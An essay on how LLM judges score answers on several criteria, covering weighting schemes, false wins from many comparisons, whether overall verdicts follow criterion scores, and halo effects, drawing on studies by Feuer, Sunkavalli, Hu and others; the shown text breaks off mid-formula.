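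A minimum standard suits qualities where no amount of helpfulness can make up for a failure. A medical chatbot that sometimes recommends fatal doses shouldn't pass just because its other answers are excellent. But a minimum average score can miss this kind of failure. If 95 answers score 7.7 on harmlessness and five score 1.0, the average is about 7.4. The minimum should therefore apply to individual answers, for example by limiting the share that score below 3.

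Wang and colleagues rank models by their score on their worst criterion, which is also what they trained MPO to improve. Among other methods, they compare MPO with Reward Soups, which averages the parameters of separately trained models. The win rates below are against the starting model, under the training setting that let models move further from it. The paper doesn't report the means, which are calculated here from its numbers.

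| | Helpful (%) | Harmless (%) | Humorous (%) | Worst (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 46.3 | 51.2 |
| Reward Soups | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 | 53.5 |

MPO scores 1.5 points higher on the worst criterion but 2.3 points lower on the mean. If harmlessness and humour have equal weights, MPO has the higher weighted average only when helpfulness gets more than about 74% of the total weight. Both models lose to the starting model on helpfulness, so neither would pass a rule that training must not make any quality worse. Under the stricter setting, MPO leads on both measures, with 53.1% against 50.0% on the worst criterion and 55.0% against 51.9% on the mean. Wang and colleagues' ranking rule therefore changes the winner in one of their two settings.

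Weighted sums and worst-score rules both assume that a point means the same on every criterion. If a strict judge never gives more than 6 for honesty while the other scores range from 7 to 9, a worst-score rule will always return the honesty score and ignore the rest. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem in training and rescale their reward functions to avoid it. A common remedy is to subtract the average score on each criterion and divide by the standard deviation. But each result then depends on which models are compared, so adding a new model can change the ranking of the old ones.

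Pareto dominance needs no weights and no common scale. It depends only on which model is ahead on each criterion, so stretching one of the scales doesn't change the result. However, it often fails to rank two models, especially with many criteria. If the order of two models on each criterion were a coin toss, one would dominate the other 25% of the time with three criteria and only 0.2% of the time with ten.

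Researchers can also publish all the scores without combining them, which preserves information that different users need. When Yang and colleagues added fairness to the objectives of their two larger MetaAligner models, the win rates for fairness rose, but those for qualities such as readability and factuality fell. That trade-off might suit someone who runs a debating site but not someone who writes instructions for medicines. Still, a developer who can release only one model has to weigh the scores somehow. Without a stated rule, the developer can easily choose the weights after seeing which model won on which criteria.

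### Who picks the criteria and the weights?

Researchers usually choose the criteria, though often the labels in their dataset already determine the choice. Yang and colleagues took their main objectives from the labels in their training datasets and based the descriptions on Wikipedia definitions. Under their description, a helpful answer provides useful resources and suggestions. Zhou and colleagues consider only how well an answer addresses the question. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, "Canberra" fully meets Zhou and colleagues' definition but falls short of Yang and colleagues' because it offers no further resources or suggestions. Helpfulness win rates from the two papers therefore don't measure the same thing.

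When criteria are weighted equally, a quality counts for more if several criteria cover it. UltraFeedback has four criteria, including both honesty and truthfulness, so these two closely related qualities make up half of an equal average. Zhou and colleagues found a similar overlap in a test of long answers based on Wikipedia passages. A model could improve both factuality and completeness by copying the passage, so in one experiment they replaced completeness with overall human preference.

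Equal weights can also give a minor quality a large influence. Yang and colleagues average the win rates for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour on a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. They compare MetaAligner with Aligner, an earlier rewriting model that they trained only on helpfulness. MetaAligner's average is 6.2 points higher than that of the Aligner model of the same size, and humour accounts for 4.3 of those points. The two models score almost the same on helpfulness, at 82.0% and 81.9%. A developer of a tax assistant, for which humour matters little, would probably see a much smaller advantage than the average suggests.

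A list of criteria can leave out something important, and telling the judge to ignore everything outside each criterion can make the gap worse. Wang and colleagues score helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, but not honesty. They instruct the judge to consider only how effectively an answer addresses the question when scoring helpfulness, and not to focus on correctness when scoring harmlessness. Response A's claim to have checked the user's medical records might therefore not count against it in any of the three comparisons, unless the judge treated the claim as a risk. An overall judge could at least notice the claim and mark the answer down.

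Researchers can reduce this risk by adding an open question, such as whether the answer has any serious fault that the criteria don't cover. They can also have people read a sample of the answers that scored well. In Zhou and colleagues' test of long answers, sampled answers showed that models trained mainly for factuality or completeness sometimes copied passages word for word. The scores for those two criteria would not have revealed the copying, because it raises both.

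Specialists can write better lists of criteria, as doctors did for HealthBench, but they can't set every weight on expertise alone. A doctor can explain how dangerous a missed warning is, but the people who would bear the risk should also help decide how much danger a company should accept in exchange for fewer unnecessary refusals.

### How many calls does it take?

Scoring each criterion in a separate call makes the cost grow with the number of criteria. Yang and colleagues' experiment used 1,200 questions, six versions of each answer and four objectives, which comes to 28,800 scores for one underlying model. They used GPT-4 Turbo to keep evaluation costs down.

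Arena-Hard's 1,000 overall verdicts per model would become 3,000 if the judge compared helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty separately in both orders. Li and colleagues reported a cost of $20 per model, which would rise to about $60 if every call cost the same. Most teams could afford that once, but the cost adds up over dozens of training runs, and a ten-item checklist would need ten calls per answer. Scoring all the criteria in one call avoids the extra requests, but the criteria may then influence one another.

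In their test of long answers, Zhou and colleagues avoided the cost of GPT judges by reusing the reward models from training as evaluators. This is partly circular, since training had already optimised the tested models for those same scores. They left best-of-$n$ out of the main comparison because it generates many answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest, which would have given it an unfair advantage when the same reward model did the grading.

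### More criteria, more false wins

Each additional criterion gives luck another chance to produce a win. Suppose a new training method is no better than the old one, and the statistical test on each criterion has a 5% chance of declaring it better anyway. With $k$ independent criteria, the chance of at least one false win is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

The chance is 14% for three criteria and 40% for ten. If the criteria rise and fall together, as helpfulness and instruction-following often might, the chance is lower but still at least 5%.

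The simplest safeguard is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With three criteria, a win counts only if a result that strong would occur by chance less than 1.7% of the time. This keeps the total risk of a false win at or below 5% even if the criteria are related, but it makes small real improvements harder to detect.

The correction matters for claims that a method is better on at least one dimension. A claim that it is better on every dimension requires every test to succeed, so adding criteria makes a true claim harder to prove but does not make a false one more likely. If a method is better on three independent criteria and each test has an 80% chance of detecting this, all three will succeed only 51% of the time.

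Yang and colleagues report 300 changes in win rate, from three sizes of MetaAligner, ten underlying models and ten objectives, and 299 of them are gains. Luck is unlikely to explain such a consistent result, but a shared bias could. GPT-4 judged every comparison, and for UltraFeedback it had also supplied the preferences used to train MetaAligner. A model could gain on all four UltraFeedback objectives by learning to produce responses that GPT-4 rates highly.

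False wins can also come from choices that aren't presented as tests, such as which results to plot. Zhou and colleagues evaluated their models after every tenth of a pass through the training data and plotted only the results on a Pareto front. When there are many noisy measurements, some reach the front partly by chance. This affects both methods they compared, but it may favor the one with more measurements. Researchers can check for this effect by evaluating the selected models again on new questions.

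Teams have the same freedom in choosing weights. After seeing the scores, a team that prefers model S can choose weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and a team that prefers M can call equal weights the natural choice. Publishing the criteria, weights and minimum standards before running the judge would prevent this.

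## Does the overall verdict follow from the scores on the criteria?

When a judge scores two answers on several criteria and then picks an overall winner, researchers can check whether the winner follows from the scores. Feuer and colleagues did this for Arena-Hard in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025). For three of their four judges, the scores explained less than 60% of the variation in the overall verdicts, and for one judge as little as a tenth. Some of the variation would be left unexplained even if a judge followed its instructions.

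### The experiment

Feuer and colleagues used Arena-Hard's first 500 prompts but wrote their own judge prompt. It asks the judge to compare a model's answer with a baseline answer on five criteria:

| Criterion | What a good answer does |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Gets the facts right and follows all instructions |
| Completeness | Gives the reader all the information needed |
| Safety | Answers only the safe parts of a request that could cause harm or break a law |
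| Conciseness | Leaves out unnecessary detail |
| Style | Varies its wording, shows creativity and keeps a friendly tone |

For each criterion, the judge writes a short justification and picks one of Arena-Hard's five labels. It then considers how much each criterion should count for this task and subject, and how serious each fault is, and picks an overall verdict from the same five labels. All six verdicts come from a joint call.

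The four judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two open-weight reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B (a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1). None of them is a standard Arena-Hard judge, and the standard prompt doesn't ask for scores on criteria. The experiment therefore tests whether judges can apply a list of criteria consistently, and is only indirect evidence about published Arena-Hard scores.

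Feuer and colleagues call their measure schematic adherence. They turn the labels into numbers from 1 to 5 and look for the formula that best predicts the overall verdict $o_i$ in comparison $i$ from the five criterion scores $f_{i1}, \dots, f_{i5}$:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

Each $\beta_j$ is the weight the judge appears to give criterion $j$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the formula's error. A second, polynomial formula adds the square of each score and the product of each pair of scores. The products could capture, for example, a judge that gives weight to style only when the answer is correct.

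The result is R squared, the share of the squared error that the formula removes compared with guessing the average verdict every time. If the squared errors add up to 100 when guessing the average and 26 when using the formula, R squared is 0.74 and 26% of the variance remains unexplained. Schematic adherence is the R squared of whichever formula fits better.

### How much the criteria explained

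Feuer and colleagues had the judges assess two sets of models. The first consisted mostly of fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, and the second contained newer models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table gives the share of variance that the better formula left unexplained:

| Judge | First set, no reasoning | Second set, no reasoning | Second set, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | – | – |
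| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% | – | – |
| QwQ-32B | 60.0% | 60.6% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 90.5% | 87.4% | 70.8% |

According to the abstract, more than 90% of DeepSeek's variance is unexplained. In the main text, the criteria explain as little as 6.8%, which would leave 93.2%. That 6.8% comes from the linear formula, however, and the polynomial formula explains 9.5%, so by the paper's own definition the unexplained share is 90.5%. The share exceeds 90% only for the first set of models and with reasoning turned off, although this judge was built to reason.

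A figure caption gives an average of about 55% unexplained, but the eight results in the table average 61.5%. The average falls to about 55% only if it includes a ninth result, the 0% for the final Arena-Hard ranking, which is not a set of verdicts.

Reasoning helped both open models. Feuer and colleagues call the improvement modest, but for DeepSeek it was 16.6 points.

### Why a careful judge could score badly

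The judge's instructions are to weigh the criteria differently for different tasks, but the regression fits one set of weights to all 500 prompts. A judge that counted only correctness on coding prompts and only style on creative ones, with equal numbers of each, would always give verdicts that follow from its scores. But a single formula would have to give each criterion half weight on every prompt, and if the two scores were unrelated, it would explain only 50% of the variance in the verdicts. With five unrelated criteria that each decide a fifth of the prompts, it would explain 20%. The polynomial terms don't help, because they contain no information about the topic.

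Feuer and colleagues were aware of this. Their appendix defines a version with separate weights for clusters of similar questions, but their results table covers only the pooled formulas. The cluster version would better test whether a judge follows this prompt.

GPT-4o-mini received the same instruction about weights and left only 26.2% unexplained, so the instruction doesn't always produce a bad result. But GPT-4o-mini may have done well because it didn't follow the instruction and used similar weights everywhere, which would lower the unexplained share.

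The overall verdict may also differ from the criterion scores for good reasons that the labels are too coarse to show. A misspelt name and an invented drug dose in response A can both lead to "B better" on correctness, but the judge is prompted to consider how serious each fault is before giving the final verdict.

Random variation also lowers R squared. Yorke ran GPT-4.1 on the same Arena-Hard comparisons three times, with the same instructions and at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness. On average, 21.2% of prompts switched among win, tie and loss between any two runs. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.763 between runs. The changes were concentrated among close calls, with 43.4% of exact ties changing compared with about 5% of prompts that had a clear winner.

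However, one can't simply subtract this noise from Feuer and colleagues' figures. Their judges wrote the criterion scores and the verdict in one reply, so a judge that rated an answer differently on another run might change both together, and R squared would stay the same. Only randomness that enters after the criterion scores weakens the link between those scores and the verdict. Researchers could measure it by fixing the scores and having the judge write the final verdict several times. If two such verdicts correlated at 0.8 across all comparisons, no formula based on the scores could explain more than 80% of the variance in the verdicts.

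Failed replies are a smaller problem. When Feuer and colleagues' program couldn't find a score in a reply, it recorded a tie. On the first set of models this happened for 13.5% of DeepSeek's scores but only 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's. Even if every failure made the scores unrelated to the verdict, removing the failures would raise DeepSeek's explained share only from 9.5% to about 11%. The failures matter more for GPT-3.5-Turbo, because 33.1% of its safety scores were missing.

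So the measure mixes at least three things: weights that properly vary, random noise, and considerations outside the criteria, such as answer length. Only the last clearly departs from the rubric. Varying weights might account for a large part of the figures for QwQ-32B and GPT-3.5-Turbo, but they are unlikely to account for all of DeepSeek's 90.5%, since even the extreme five-criterion example reaches only 80%.

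High schematic adherence isn't proof of good judgment either. A judge that picked its criterion scores at random and averaged them would have almost perfect adherence.

The judges are also old. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and the other two are small by current standards. Yorke used a newer judge but collected only overall verdicts, so her data can't show whether newer judges' verdicts follow their scores more closely.

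### Five criteria, almost one ranking

Feuer and colleagues also checked whether the five criteria measure different things. On the first set of models, most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93, averaged over the four judges. Rank correlation compares only the order of the scores. A factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden scores that could account for the five criterion scores, also failed to separate the criteria cleanly. Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse and conclude that the benchmark can't measure the criteria as distinct qualities.

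Part of the overlap comes from the judge's prompt, where correctness and conciseness have identically worded guidance that short answers usually score higher. Correctness also includes following instructions about style.

The choice of models also contributes to the correlations between criteria. The first set contains both GPT-4 and OPT-125m, a 2022 model with 125 million parameters that probably loses on nearly everything. A few models this weak raise all the correlations, much as adding beginners to a chess tournament would raise the correlation between opening and endgame skill. Two fine-tuned copies of one base model differ far less, and their scores might vary more from one criterion to another. The next section covers whether a judge's general impression of an answer also affects its scores on individual criteria.

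Feuer and colleagues don't specify whether they correlated single verdicts or the models' average scores, which matters for the previous argument. If single verdicts correlate at 0.93, changing the weights from topic to topic hardly alters the outcome, because all five scores rise and fall together. The judge in the five-criterion example would then have an R squared of about 0.94 instead of 0.20, so the instruction to vary the weights could no longer explain a low R squared. If only the models' averages correlate at 0.93, the instruction could still explain it, but the correlations are less surprising, because stronger models tend to be better at most things.

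### The psychometric index

Psychometrics is the study of how well tests measure what they are meant to measure. Feuer and colleagues borrow three statistics from it and average them into a single index:

$$R_{\text{psychometric}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\bar{\alpha} + \overline{\text{CLR}} + (1 - \overline{\text{HTMT}})\right)$$

Cronbach's alpha ($\alpha$) is high if models that score well on one question also score well on the others. The cross-loading ratio (CLR, rescaled to between 0 and 1) is high if each criterion is tied mainly to its own hidden factor. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) compares correlations between different criteria with correlations within one criterion, and lower is better.

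They then convert the index into an uncertainty on the five-point scale by multiplying $\sqrt{1-R_{\text{psychometric}}}$ by 4, the distance from 1 to 5. This makes almost any benchmark look unreliable, since even an excellent index of 0.9 gives an uncertainty of 1.26 points. The usual standard error of measurement multiplies the same square root by the standard deviation of the scores, which would give 0.32 points if that deviation were 1. Their uncertainty therefore shouldn't be read as how much a score would change if someone reran the benchmark.

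A deeper problem with using alpha to assess a judge is that even a perfect marker can get a low alpha. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) uses short science answers built so that the correct marks were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 of them against ten-item checklists and got 4.7% of the items wrong. The version of alpha for yes-or-no marks was 0.522 for the judge's marks and 0.523 for the correct marks, so anyone who took 0.52 as the judge's reliability would have to say the same of a perfect marker. In simulations with the same error rate, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved the statistic from 0.01 to 0.68.

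Zhu discusses Feuer and colleagues' use of alpha to compare four judges on the same benchmark. Using the same benchmark is a strength because it removes the effect of the answers from the comparison. But a higher alpha doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate judge, because consistent errors, such as overrating the same model on every question, can raise alpha.

### Why the final ranking looks so orderly

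Feuer and colleagues repeated the regression on the final ranking, which they computed from GPT-4o-mini's verdicts using the Bradley–Terry step (which they call Elo). The linear formula had an R squared of 0.998 and the polynomial one had 1.000. On the same judge's raw verdicts, the regression had left 26.2% of the variance unexplained. They take this contrast as evidence that converting verdicts into a ranking hides uncertainty.

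Averaging would produce much the same effect as the Bradley–Terry step. If the unexplained part of a verdict is random, its influence on a model's average over 500 prompts is about 22 times smaller than on a single verdict. Between the first two of Yorke's repeated runs, for example, 105 prompts changed outcome, but 56 moved towards the tested model and 49 towards the baseline, so the changes mostly cancelled out. The overall scores from all three runs fell between 52.8 and 54.0. To show that the Bradley–Terry step does something worse than averaging, Feuer and colleagues would have to compare its ranking with one based on each model's average score.

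The polynomial fit is even weaker evidence. The polynomial has 21 coefficients, but the first set has only 12 models. If each model supplies one data point, as seems likely for a ranking, the polynomial can fit any ranking perfectly, even a random one.

Feuer and colleagues' warning does hold for models that are close together. Yorke ranked her tested model among 27 others using Arena-Hard's own scoring, and it came 11th, 7th and 11th in three identical runs.

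### Scoring one criterion at a time

Scoring all the criteria in one call might have caused the failures, since each score could influence the next. To check, Feuer and colleagues had judges score some criteria in separate calls. The models' scores changed dramatically, but their ranking stayed largely the same. The researchers conclude that scoring the criteria together doesn't cause the failures.

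This claim goes further than the test supports. The test used separate calls for correctness, conciseness and style, but not for safety or completeness. A stable ranking is also easy to get when the models range from OPT-125m to GPT-4. Such a ranking doesn't show whether the correlations between criteria fall when the judge can't see its other scores, and checking that would be a more direct test.

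If one team scores correctness in a joint call and another in a separate call, their numbers aren't comparable, even with the same judge and definition, because the format changes the scores. A statement such as "correctness rose by five points" makes sense only if the format stayed the same.

### Treating the gap as bias

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, uses schematic adherence to correct a judge's scores. It proposes estimating how far a bias could move the scores, then shrinking them towards a central value and adding random noise. This is meant to guarantee that a bias of the measured size will rarely shift the results by more than a chosen tolerance, $\tau$.

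For most biases, they estimate the effect by changing something irrelevant, such as an answer's formatting, and recording how much the scores move. For the gap between criteria and verdict they use the regression instead:

$$S = \sqrt{1 - R^2}$$

GPT-4o-mini's R squared of 0.74 gives a value of 0.51, and DeepSeek's 0.10 gives 0.95. This value counts everything the regression can't explain as bias, including random noise and any weights that the judge properly varied. Nothing was changed and rescored, so the value doesn't measure the effect of any particular factor.

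The shrinking can be severe. If the researcher sets $\tau$ to 0.5 and accepts a 1% risk that the guarantee fails, then with $S = 0.95$ the method's formula requires the scores to shrink to less than 4% of their original spread. Two answers with scores of 1 and 5 would end up less than 0.15 points apart. The paper gives $\tau$ as 0.5 in the abstract but 0.05 in the description of the settings, so it is unclear how strict its test was.

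The corrected results had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. This measures how much of the original order survived, not whether that order was right. The correction can change the order only through the noise it adds, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves the order unchanged. Feuer and colleagues do not claim that the corrected scores are accurate.

The 2026 paper does not independently support the original finding either, because it uses the same benchmark and the same four judges and cites the R squared range from 2025.

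### Does an overall win count as a win on safety or honesty?

Even with perfect schematic adherence, a model could win overall and lose on safety, because a lead on correctness can outweigh the loss. A reader who knew the judge's weights could see how much safety counted, but Feuer and colleagues' results table doesn't list them, and correlations between the criteria would make them hard to estimate. If two criteria correlate at 0.93, the standard error of each one's weight is about 2.7 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. The regression can then show that the criteria together predict the verdict without showing how much each one contributes.

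The experiment is even less informative about honesty, because honesty isn't one of the five criteria. A false claim like the one about medical records would probably count only as a correctness error.

The team with two fine-tuned copies therefore can't use an overall win to show that one copy is safer or more honest than the other. It needs separate results on those qualities, from prompts that give a model a real chance to do harm or to claim something it doesn't know. Two answers to a request to fix a sorting function will usually tie on safety. If a judge reports a clear safety winner, it is probably responding to some other difference between the answers.

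## Does a good impression on one criterion raise the scores on the others?

A judge that rates one sorting function safer than another may be responding to how well the code works. Psychologists call this the halo effect, in which a rater's score on one criterion moves towards their impression of the other criteria or of the whole. If a team claims better helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, the halo effect could have made one real improvement look like three. LLM judges show signs of the effect, though the best available comparison doesn't show that they have more of it than trained people. Scoring each criterion in a separate call seems to weaken the effect but not remove it.

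### Halo and real correlation

Thorndike (1920) named the halo effect after studying ratings of people at work. In one set of ratings, schoolteachers' scores for voice correlated at 0.63 with their scores for intelligence and at 0.50 with their scores for interest in community affairs. A pleasant voice is poor evidence of either, so Thorndike concluded that the raters' general opinion of each teacher had influenced the score for voice.

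He attributed the correlation to three things: a real correlation between the qualities being rated, halo, and chance rating errors, which pull correlations down. The same three things affect LLM judges' scores. Strong models are better at most things, so even a perfect judge's scores for accuracy and completeness would correlate. If a real judge's scores correlate at 0.7, the true correlation might also be 0.7, but it might be 0.4, raised by halo, or 0.9, lowered by noise.

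Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, use "true halo" for the actual correlations between qualities and "halo error" for the effect of a general impression on specific ratings. Cooper (1981), quoted by Kim (2020) in *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect*, defined halo as "putatively inflated correlations". The inflation is only putative because a researcher who doesn't know the actual correlations can't tell whether the observed ones are too high.

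The correlations between ratings are a poor guide to how strongly the rated qualities really go together. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes in which the true correlations between qualities varied widely. These differences had only a small effect on the correlations between the ratings, and only extreme differences showed up reliably. *Nature and consequences of halo error*, a review of research on human raters, called for a moratorium on using halo measures as outcomes in applied studies, partly because nobody had found a way to separate true halo from illusory halo.

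Halo also doesn't always make ratings less accurate. Kim describes a meta-analysis by Murphy and Balzer in which halo was only weakly related to accuracy, a puzzle that Cooper had called the "halo-accuracy paradox". One reason is that accuracy depends on what the ratings are for. Suppose a model deserves 8 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness, and halo moves both scores halfway to their average of 6, so the judge reports 7 and 5. The average is still correct, so this wouldn't distort a ranking of models by average score. But the gap between the two scores has shrunk from 4 points to 2, so a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness looks half as large as it is.

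Kim lists three ways halo can arise, each of which could affect how a judge scores the first section's answer about ibuprofen and warfarin. The judge may like the answer as a whole and raise every score. One striking feature, such as the invented medical records, may dominate the judge's view of the rest. Or the judge may be unable to tell two criteria apart, which could easily happen with honesty and truthfulness. Clearer definitions might fix the third problem but would do little about the first two.

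### How to calculate residual halo

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tried to measure halo in LLM judges by first removing the part of each score that an essay's overall quality could explain. Twelve judges, including versions of Claude, Nova, Llama and Qwen, marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. They marked every essay three times, scoring all five official criteria in a single call each time. Sunkavalli preregistered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

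The calculation starts with a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in exam research. It predicts how likely judge $j$ is to give essay $n$ a score at level $k$, and not at the level below, on criterion $d$:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the quality of the essay, $\alpha_j$ the severity of the judge, $\delta_d$ the difficulty of the criterion, and $\tau_k$ the extra difficulty of reaching level $k$. Sunkavalli's version has one more term, for repeated marking. The fitted model gives an expected score for each combination of essay, judge and criterion. The residual is the actual score minus the expected score, divided by the spread the model predicts.

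Suppose the model predicts that a judge will give an essay 120 points each for argument and grammar, but the judge gives 160 for both. On another essay, the judge gives 40 points less than predicted for both. If this pattern continues, the judge's residuals (actual minus predicted scores) for argument and grammar are positively correlated. The judge's residual halo is the average correlation over all ten pairs of the five criteria.

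This removes some real correlation, but not necessarily all of it. The model gives each essay only one level of quality, so if vocabulary and grammar both depend on a writer's command of the language, their residuals can correlate without any halo. A judge with an unusual but defensible view of an essay will also have five residuals in the same direction. The subtraction can also remove too much. *Difficulties in the statistical control of halo* raised that objection to an earlier method, which subtracted an overall rating from the specific ones and so inevitably removed some real differences along with the halo.

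### The essay-scoring audit

The twelve judges had an average residual halo of 0.264. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.15, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest, at 0.49. Newer versions did not always have less halo. It fell from 0.38 in Llama 3.3 to 0.16 in Llama 4 Maverick but rose from 0.25 in Nova Lite to 0.49 in Nova 2 Lite. Before Sunkavalli removed overall quality, the correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, so treating them as halo would greatly overestimate it.

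To judge whether 0.264 was high, Sunkavalli compared it with results for human raters from ASAP, a collection of English school essays each marked by two trained raters. Two of its essay sets, 7 and 8, include separate scores for several traits. The human raters' residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on set 7 and about 0.26 on set 8, for a combined baseline of 0.148. The preregistered test required the judges' average to exceed this baseline by more than 0.10, and it did so by 0.116.

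That seemed to show that the judges had more halo than people, but the judges had marked Portuguese essays on one list of criteria and the people had marked English essays on another. Sunkavalli therefore had eleven of the judges mark the English essays on the same traits as the human raters (the provider had withdrawn access to the twelfth judge) and put everyone into one Rasch model for each essay set. The result reversed:

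| | Judges | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistered comparison, different essays | 0.15 to 0.49, mean 0.26 | 0.00 to 0.07 on set 7, 0.26 on set 8 |
| Same essays, set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays, set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge exceeded the more halo-prone human on either set. On set 8, two judges fell between the two humans.

### Why the comparison reversed

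The LLM judges' figures changed partly because the LLMs were marking different essays. But the human figures also rose, from near zero to about 0.4 on set 7, even though the human scores were the same and only the Rasch model had changed.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each score is the sum of the essay's quality, the rater's general impression of that essay, and random noise that is separate for each criterion. If impressions and noise vary equally, every rater's residual halo should be 0.5. However, the model has to estimate the essay's quality from the raters' own scores, so part of each rater's impression enters the estimate and disappears from the residuals. If the estimate is simply the average of all scores, with $m$ raters and $k$ criteria, the measured halo is

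$$\frac{(1-\frac{1}{m})-\frac{1}{mk}}{(1-\frac{1}{m})+(1-\frac{1}{mk})}$$

For five criteria, this gives 0.29 with two raters and 0.48 with thirteen. The original human baseline came from models with two raters, while the judges' figure came from a model with thirteen: twelve judges and a set of human scores. People would therefore have appeared to show less halo even if they had behaved exactly like the judges.

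The second comparison removes this problem by putting all thirteen raters in the same statistical model. But eleven of them were language models, so the estimate of an essay's quality mostly reflected what the LLM judges agreed on. If a human rater saw an essay differently, the difference would go into that person's residuals and could look like halo. The second comparison may therefore have overstated the human raters' halo, whereas the first probably understated it.

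Sunkavalli calls the question unresolved and acknowledges that the decision to run the check was biased, since it was made after the first result was known. If the judges had passed the first test, perhaps nobody would have looked for a confound. A new preregistered comparison on the same essays would be better evidence, especially if an independent panel of people rated each essay's quality.

A halo figure from essay marking wouldn't carry over to an alignment benchmark. The same judges had a median halo of 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on the other. In a laboratory study, Murphy and Anhalt (1992), *Is halo error a property of the rater*, found that human raters' halo in one session hardly predicted their halo in another when the people they rated or the behaviour they saw had changed, with stability coefficients of about 0.2. They concluded that halo depends partly on the rating situation.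 Sunkavalli's judges also had to reply within 100 tokens, which left no room to reason first. Judges that write out an analysis before scoring may behave differently.

### Damaging one quality at a time

An experiment can avoid the problem that the criteria may be truly correlated. If a researcher makes an answer worse on only one criterion, its scores on the others should stay the same, and any change in them is the judge's error.

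Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, ran a large test of this kind. They suspected that GPT-3.5 was confusing different qualities of a summary because its scores for them correlated much more strongly than human scores did, and because its explanations for a fluency score sometimes discussed other qualities. They collected 1,000 texts, including summaries and paraphrases, and had GPT-4 damage each one in 18 ways, such as adding spelling mistakes, swapping sentences around, or making the text contradict its source. Forty people checked a sample of the texts to see which qualities the damage had affected. With the most detailed definitions of those qualities, their answers matched the researchers' expectations 94.4% of the time.

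The judge then scored the original and damaged texts on eleven criteria, with one criterion in each request. The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores fell on a five-point scale for two kinds of damage:

| Damage | Grammaticality | Coherence | Simplicity | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 (target) | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Facts that contradict the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.54 | 3.68 (target) |

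A false fact in a well-formed sentence lowered a text's grammar score by 2.78 points, about three quarters as much as it lowered the score for the contradiction itself. Spelling mistakes had a smaller effect on unrelated criteria. GPT-4 may have caused some of these effects by introducing other faults while rewriting, since the human annotators checked only a sample of the edits. But small accidental faults can't plausibly explain a drop of nearly three points.

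GPT-3.5's scores also failed to reflect some of the damage they should have. Swapping sentences lowered the coherence score by only 0.15 points, while contradictory facts lowered it by 2.91. A low coherence score was therefore a better sign of a factual contradiction than of badly ordered sentences.

GPT-4, a more capable judge that Hu and colleagues tested on a fifth of the data, was better at detecting the intended damage but worse at leaving unrelated scores alone. Prometheus, an open model trained specifically as a judge, barely distinguished between the criteria.

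To reduce the spillover, Hu and colleagues tried telling the judge to rely only on the stated criterion, having it list faults before scoring, and having it check whether its evaluation had kept to the criterion. Some of these helped a little, but none had a generally significant effect. The spillover appeared even when they gave the judge no criterion, which suggests that it came from a default idea of a good text that the prompt did not override.

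These models are several generations old, so the effect sizes are weak evidence about a judge from 2026. The method is still useful because it doesn't require estimating true correlations. A team could take 200 of its own model's answers, add one false claim about medical records to each, and measure how far the judge's helpfulness and harmlessness scores fall. It would first have to decide whether its definitions of helpfulness and harmlessness allow a false claim to lower those scores. Such a claim could reasonably count as harmful if a patient might rely on it, but it shouldn't affect a readability score.

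### What separate calls can and cannot do

Scoring each criterion in a separate call keeps a judge's earlier scores out of its context. Sunkavalli tested this on 125 of the Brazilian essays with six of the cheaper judges. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six judges.

Part of that reduction could be an effect of Thorndike's chance mistakes. The audit's main setting was a temperature of 0.7, at which a judge's scores vary randomly between runs. In a joint call, a score that is high by chance may influence the four scores after it, so that they share its random error. Separate calls draw each score independently, which lowers the correlation even if the judge's general impression of the essay influences the scores just as much. Repeating the test at temperature zero would show how much of the reduction remains.

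Scoring each criterion in a separate call can stop one written score from influencing the next, but the judge still reads the whole response each time. When it scores the helpfulness of response A, it still reads the sentence about the medical records, and a bad impression of the whole answer can lower its score on every criterion. Hu and colleagues asked about one criterion at a time, yet GPT-3.5's grammar scores fell by almost three points when only the facts had changed.

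### Verdicts that depend on the rest of the list

Joint calls can also change verdicts in ways that have nothing to do with a general impression. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) defines rubric interference as a change in the verdict on one criterion when the other criteria in the request change. Let $M(c,R)[r]$ be judge $M$'s verdict on criterion $r$ when it evaluates conversation $c$ against the list $R$. A judge without interference would satisfy

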